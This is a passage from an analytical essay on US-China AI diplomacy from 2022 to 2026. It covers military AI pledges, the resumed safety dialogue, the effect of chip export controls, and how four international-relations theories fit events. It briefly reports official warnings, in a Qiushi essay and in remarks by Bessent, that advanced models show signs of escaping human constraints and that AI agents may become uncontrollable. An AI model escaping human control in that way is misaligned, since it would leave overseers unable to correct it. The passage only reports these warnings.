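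Even the broadest version would limit only how armed forces use AI, leaving both countries free to build whatever they liked. It would also be very hard to check, since an outside observer cannot easily tell whether a person approved a strike or merely watched a screen. The Lima commitment is hard to check for the same reason, but nuclear decisions are rare and governments already guard them closely, while armies make other military decisions thousands of times a day.

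Washington had reasons to present the results as favorably as it could. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Trump's party had just lost control of Congress and that his trip produced few tangible victories. On the same day in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks without setting a date or planning arms control talks, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with their declaration. The promise about AI was similarly vague.

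Bessent said that the military pledge had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, he said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that were being used in cyberattacks. He apparently saw no contradiction in promising restraint in one area while pursuing supremacy in the rest.

### Why the two governments began to talk

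Many things besides the American aim changed between 2022 and 2026, and several of them could explain why the talks resumed.

By September 2026, concern about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of Trump and Xi's agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). In April, a month before Trump went to Beijing, Anthropic had restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a leap in its hacking ability. The research group Epoch AI later judged that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was less clear.

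The proposed topics fit this explanation. Bessent said the two countries might discuss how to respond to AI agents that nobody can control and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities beyond governments (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). Both countries face these dangers. But no official has said publicly that Mythos was the reason for the talks, and Bessent's interview shows that fear of hacking can also be used to argue for staying ahead.

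A more ordinary explanation is the trade negotiations. Both governments wanted to preserve their tariff truce and give their leaders something to sign, and an AI dialogue was easy to agree to. The same officials handled both subjects, so the Americans could add AI to existing talks. If this is the main reason, the dialogue depends on the truce, which itself appeared to depend on a G20 meeting in Miami in mid-December, according to AsiaOne. A trade dispute, over soybeans for example, could then harm AI safety more than any speech about dominance.

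Chinese officials may also have become more worried about AI for reasons of their own. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

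*Qiushi* is a better guide to official thinking than an appeal in an English-language newspaper, because its main readers are party officials who look to it for guidance. The essay appeared two months after the governments reached their agreement, so it cannot have caused it, but the party's concern probably predates that November. Xi had told the Politburo about "unprecedented risks" in April 2025. Such alarm gives China a reason to cooperate that is independent of American aims, but it could just as easily persuade Chinese leaders that they must not let the United States develop the technology first.

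The role of the gap between the two countries is less clear. Berkowitz reads the September agreement as an acknowledgment that each country is serious competition for the other, and Chinese models had come surprisingly close to American ones that year. A leading country that sees its rival catching up has more to gain from the rival's restraint. In Stafford and Trager's model, too, a bargain is possible only when the gap is neither very large nor very small. But China was still far behind in chips, which would make an agreement less likely, and nobody outside the two governments knows which measure their leaders were considering.

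### Whether chip controls hardened China or gave Washington leverage

Export controls are the part of the American pursuit of supremacy that affects China most directly. They could make Beijing too resentful to cooperate on safety, or Washington could offer to ease them in exchange for cooperation.

China retaliated against the American chip export controls, first by challenging them at the World Trade Organization in December 2022. In 2023 it began requiring licenses to export gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need. In December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States, one day after Washington tightened the chip rules again. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on rare earths, which manufacturers use in products ranging from magnets to missiles.

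All of this retaliation was economic, and none of it prevented talks about AI safety. China agreed to the Geneva talks a month after the October 2023 controls. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again to cover overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. Three days later, at a meeting with Trump in Shenzhen, Xi called for closer coordination on AI risks, even though chips were still in dispute (Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). If controls made China refuse to discuss safety, that meeting would have been a natural time to refuse.

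The controls shaped what Chinese officials wanted to talk about. In Geneva, they spent at least part of the only session complaining about chips. The controls may also be why China has offered so little beyond talk, but that is impossible to confirm because no public document records China turning down an American request for inspection.

The evidence that chip controls give the United States leverage over China on AI safety is no better. Since 2022 China has made no public commitment on AI safety in return for easier access to chips. The clearest bargain over export controls came in October 2025, when China suspended its new rare earth rules for a year and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China used its own controls to get American ones loosened, and AI safety was not part of the exchange.

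Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they could buy with a license, because China was trying to build its own. He thought China was probably many years behind. Beijing may have been telling companies to buy Chinese chips, or buyers may not have trusted a supply that Washington could cut off at any time. In either case, an offer to sell slightly older chips is unlikely to lead to much cooperation.

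If China made its own chips, safety agreements would also be harder to verify. Inspectors might be able to track AI chips today because one Taiwanese company makes almost all the advanced ones. They would find it much harder to count chips from Chinese factories without Beijing's help. But if China no longer depended on foreign chips, it would be less afraid that an inventory of its computing power would help the United States plan an embargo.

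Sheehan would not use chip controls as leverage even if they gave the United States any. He wants the United States to walk away if China offers to do more on safety only in return for looser controls, because he thinks a government that treats safety as a concession will do it half-heartedly. This is persuasive for research and testing, which depend on effort and skill that outsiders cannot easily judge. It is less persuasive for a limit that inspectors could check, such as a halt to a large training run, because they could confirm that the run had stopped whatever the government's motive.

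McGuire predicted that China would be more willing to accept limits if the American lead were much wider. This is still untested, because the controls have not produced an eighteen-month lead in models and the American government has not proposed a limit for China to accept.

### How the four views fit the record

The United States and China cooperated more after January 2025 than before it, contrary to what one would expect if seeking supremacy drives rivals away. Biden spoke of competition that both sides would manage, and during his term the two governments held one round of talks and made one narrow promise about nuclear weapons. They created a standing dialogue and an incident channel under Trump, who spoke openly of dominance.

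Supporters of this view can fairly answer that these agreements require China to give up almost nothing. In Powell's model, a rival has reason to break off bargaining when a deal would leave it much weaker, and a telephone line does not have that effect. The view predicts trouble over inspections and caps, which neither government has publicly proposed.

China's agreement to talks is only weak evidence against the view. Someone who starts with even odds that the view is right might put the chance of China agreeing to talks at 80 percent if it is right and 90 percent if it is wrong. China's agreement should then lower their confidence only from 50 to 47 percent. Letting foreign inspectors into its data centers would be much stronger evidence. If the chance of that were 5 percent if the view is right and 30 percent if it is wrong, their confidence should fall from 50 to 14 percent. These figures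 are invented, but any reasonable ones would give the same contrast, and everything China has accepted since 2022 is weak evidence, as the talks are.

Hegemonic stability theory implies that a dominant state will write safety rules and pay for them, which fits the American record only in part. The United States did propose the alert system, and China accepted it. Pax Silica also fits Gilpin's picture of a leader that organizes other states around its own interests. But on safety the administration has mostly refused to lead. It declined to sign in Paris, asked the G20 to stay out and rejected global governance in principle, while China tried to found the international organization. This looks more like Kindleberger's account of America in the 1930s, which could have led but would not. The theory's defenders could argue that the American lead in models has never been large enough to count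 as dominance, in which case these years do not test the theory.

Skeptics of arms control can claim that their view fits the results best. They would have predicted talks, vague norms and no verified limits, and that is what the two countries have. China's complaint in Geneva and Xi's call for safeguards in September also look like attempts to help the side that is behind. The skeptics' explanation fits less well. They expect agreements to fail because the rival cheats or keeps inspectors out, but China has had no agreement to break and, as far as is publicly known, has not turned any inspectors away. American officials who share the skeptics' outlook did not ask for a verified limit, so the lack of one is poor evidence that China would have refused it. The talks also did not win China the relief from chip controls that it wanted.

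The events of 2026 partly support the view that a leading country can stay ahead and still reassure its rival. Relations between the two countries' leaders warmed, and in Shenzhen they agreed to draw up a plan for what the Chinese call "strategic stability". According to Xinhua, Trump also said there that the United States did not support independence for Taiwan. China had twice broken off talks over Taiwan. Cooperation on AI grew in the same year. Perhaps Chinese leaders cared more about these diplomatic signals than about the wording of a memorandum on AI.

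But the United States gave no assurance about how it would use a decisive advantage in AI, and it put up nothing that it would lose by breaking its word. It tightened the chip controls the week of the summit. On this view, a leader that offers no such reassurance should find its rival hard to win over, yet China kept agreeing to talk. Reassurance may not have been necessary for a dialogue, which requires little of either side. Neither Washington nor Beijing has yet tested whether it would be enough for an inspection.
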